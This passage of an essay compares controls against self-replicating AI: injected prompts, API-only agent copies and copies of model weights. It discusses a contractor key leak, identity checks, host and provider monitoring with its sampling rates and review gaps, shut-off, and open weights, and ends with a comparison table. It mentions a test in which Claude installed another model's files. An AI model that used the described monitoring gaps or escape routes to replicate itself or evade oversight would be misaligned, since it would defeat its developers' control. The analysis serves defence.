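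An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows why guarding the weights is not enough. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. ai.rud.is adds that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody touched the weights, and an API-only agent wouldn't have needed them, because the key alone would have let it run on one of the company's strongest models.

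Credentials that expire quickly or work only from approved locations reduce this risk. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, such as staff having to log in repeatedly and automated jobs failing when a credential expires.

### Identity checks by cloud and payment companies

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that financial companies look for ways to detect agents among their customers and decide when to require stricter proof of identity. These checks could stop an agent from opening an account, receiving money, or paying for servers and model calls. They would apply equally to an exfiltrated model that rents its GPUs.

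This is a proposal, and the closest published test is the simulated identity check in RepliBench, which every model failed in early 2025. That result is too old to be strong evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that an agent may not need its own account. The agent in the essay's example used a real customer's account, and that customer would have passed any check. The essay also mentions hosting services with free tiers, which involve no payment company, and people who might knowingly help an agent.

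Stricter checks on accounts and payments make services slower and more intrusive for legitimate users. They don't affect self-replicating prompts, which need no new account or payment to spread. They also don't affect a copy of the weights running on a hijacked computer, because the computer's owner pays for the electricity.

### Monitoring by hosts and model providers

A hosting company can look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends this as a first sign of an API-only agent, although many legitimate applications do the same. According to the essay, some fairly independent agents will probably have responsible owners, and it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. A host that shuts down servers on weak evidence will cut off paying customers who have done nothing wrong.

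A copy of the weights makes no calls to a provider, so whoever hosts it would have to notice its GPU use or the transfer of its files. If it runs on a hijacked office server, only the server's owner is in a position to notice these signs.

Model providers can see more because they process the requests. Anthropic's September report covers groups it observed misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. This is good evidence that providers can detect organized misuse, but not that they can detect an agent quietly doing ordinary work.

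Linking requests over time helps detect attacks made up of requests that look harmless one at a time. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models for this reason. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that same customer, and it found several of these cases only by looking across many requests. Keeping data reduces privacy, and some customers chose the service because it kept none.

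Inside an AI company, monitoring can catch both routes, but for different reasons. Injected text has to appear many times to spread. The Anthropic update from April argues that if a large piece of harmful text reached hundreds of instances of a model over a few days, an employee or researcher would probably come across it. By August, Anthropic's monitor covered only 0.2% of one class of internal traffic. If 300 random exchanges in that traffic contained the text, a sample of that size would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be 86% with 1,000 exchanges and 0.2% with a single exchange.

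A model that tries to steal its own weights may do so in only one session, but it would probably need many steps. The February report describes an AI supervisor that checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees, with each check covering everything earlier in the session. If the supervisor checked 10% of actions at random, and an agent took 20 actions starting with the first suspicious one, it would have an 88% chance of checking at least one of them. It recognized 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks. However, it flagged about 10,000 items a week, and after automatic filtering a researcher read only summaries and about 20 full transcripts, so some of the real attacks that it flagged could still have gone unread.

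### Shutting off the model

A provider can block self-replicating text or refuse an API-only agent's requests without finding every copy. But the text may still spread among assistants that use other providers, and the agent may find another provider.

When a copy runs on local weights, no provider can refuse it service. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, calls the Toronto prototype "self-sustaining", but in the main experiment, turning off the researchers' shared GPUs would have stopped every copy. A finished worm of this design could not be stopped from one place, so defenders would have to clean the infected machines one by one.

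### How open weights change the picture

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. An agent can download the weights from a public site, as some did in the Palisade study, so egress limits, two-person approval and encryption at the developer's offices do not limit its spread. A leak has the same effect. In its 2024 study, RAND counted at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

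Strong security around one model's weights also doesn't stop that model from spreading another. In the Palisade tests covered by Euronews (2026), Claude installed Qwen's files, and Anthropic's weight security did not affect the result. Anthropic could have intervened only through Claude's refusals or by cutting off the account.

Open weights also weaken some of the controls on self-replicating prompts and API-only agents. A company that runs its assistant on a downloaded model has to install a safer version itself, and until it does, prompts that the newer version would ignore can still spread through the assistant. An API-only agent that uses an open-weight model can switch to another host or a private copy when one company refuses to serve it.

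The remaining controls are at the destination: patched machines, protected credentials, and hosting and payment companies that notice unusual customers. These controls depend on a very large number of organizations, many of which have never released or even used an AI model. The developer's main control is the decision to publish, which RAND argues should depend on whether a model's risks justify restricting access to it.

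### The controls compared

The table assumes that each control works as its designers intend. "Guarded" weights are those that their developer has not published.

| Control | Self-replicating prompt | API-only copy | Weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | No effect | No effect | Slow the theft of guarded weights, especially large files; no effect on public weights |
| Access control and encryption of weights | No effect | No effect | Make guarded weights harder to steal or use; no effect on public weights |
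| Training against injections | Lowers the chance that an assistant obeys | No effect on a running copy | No effect on a running copy |
| Warnings in the prompt | Very effective against persuasive text in one study; written rules did much less in another | No effect on a running copy | No effect on a running copy |
| Separating data from instructions | Blocked every demonstrated attack on one framework; cost unknown | No effect on a running copy | No effect on a running copy |
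| Human approval before sending or acting | Can stop spread even if imperfect, but attention fades | Can stop the first copy only | Can stop the first copy only |
| Narrower permission to write or send | Stops spread if strict enough, at the cost of useful work | Can stop the first copy only | Can stop the first copy only |
| Patching | Closes particular channels in particular products | Helps if the copy breaks into machines | Helps if the copy breaks into machines |
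| Protecting credentials | Limits the damage more than the spread | Denies access to models and servers | Hinders break-ins and the theft of guarded weights |
| Identity and payment checks | No effect | Hinder renting servers and buying model calls | Hinder renting GPUs; no effect on hijacked machines |
| Monitoring by hosts | Mail and document services can look for repeated text | Can reveal servers that call model providers | Can reveal rented GPUs in unusual use; hijacked machines depend on their owners |
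| Provider shut-off | Stops text that relies on that provider's model | Stops the copy unless it can change providers | No effect on local weights |
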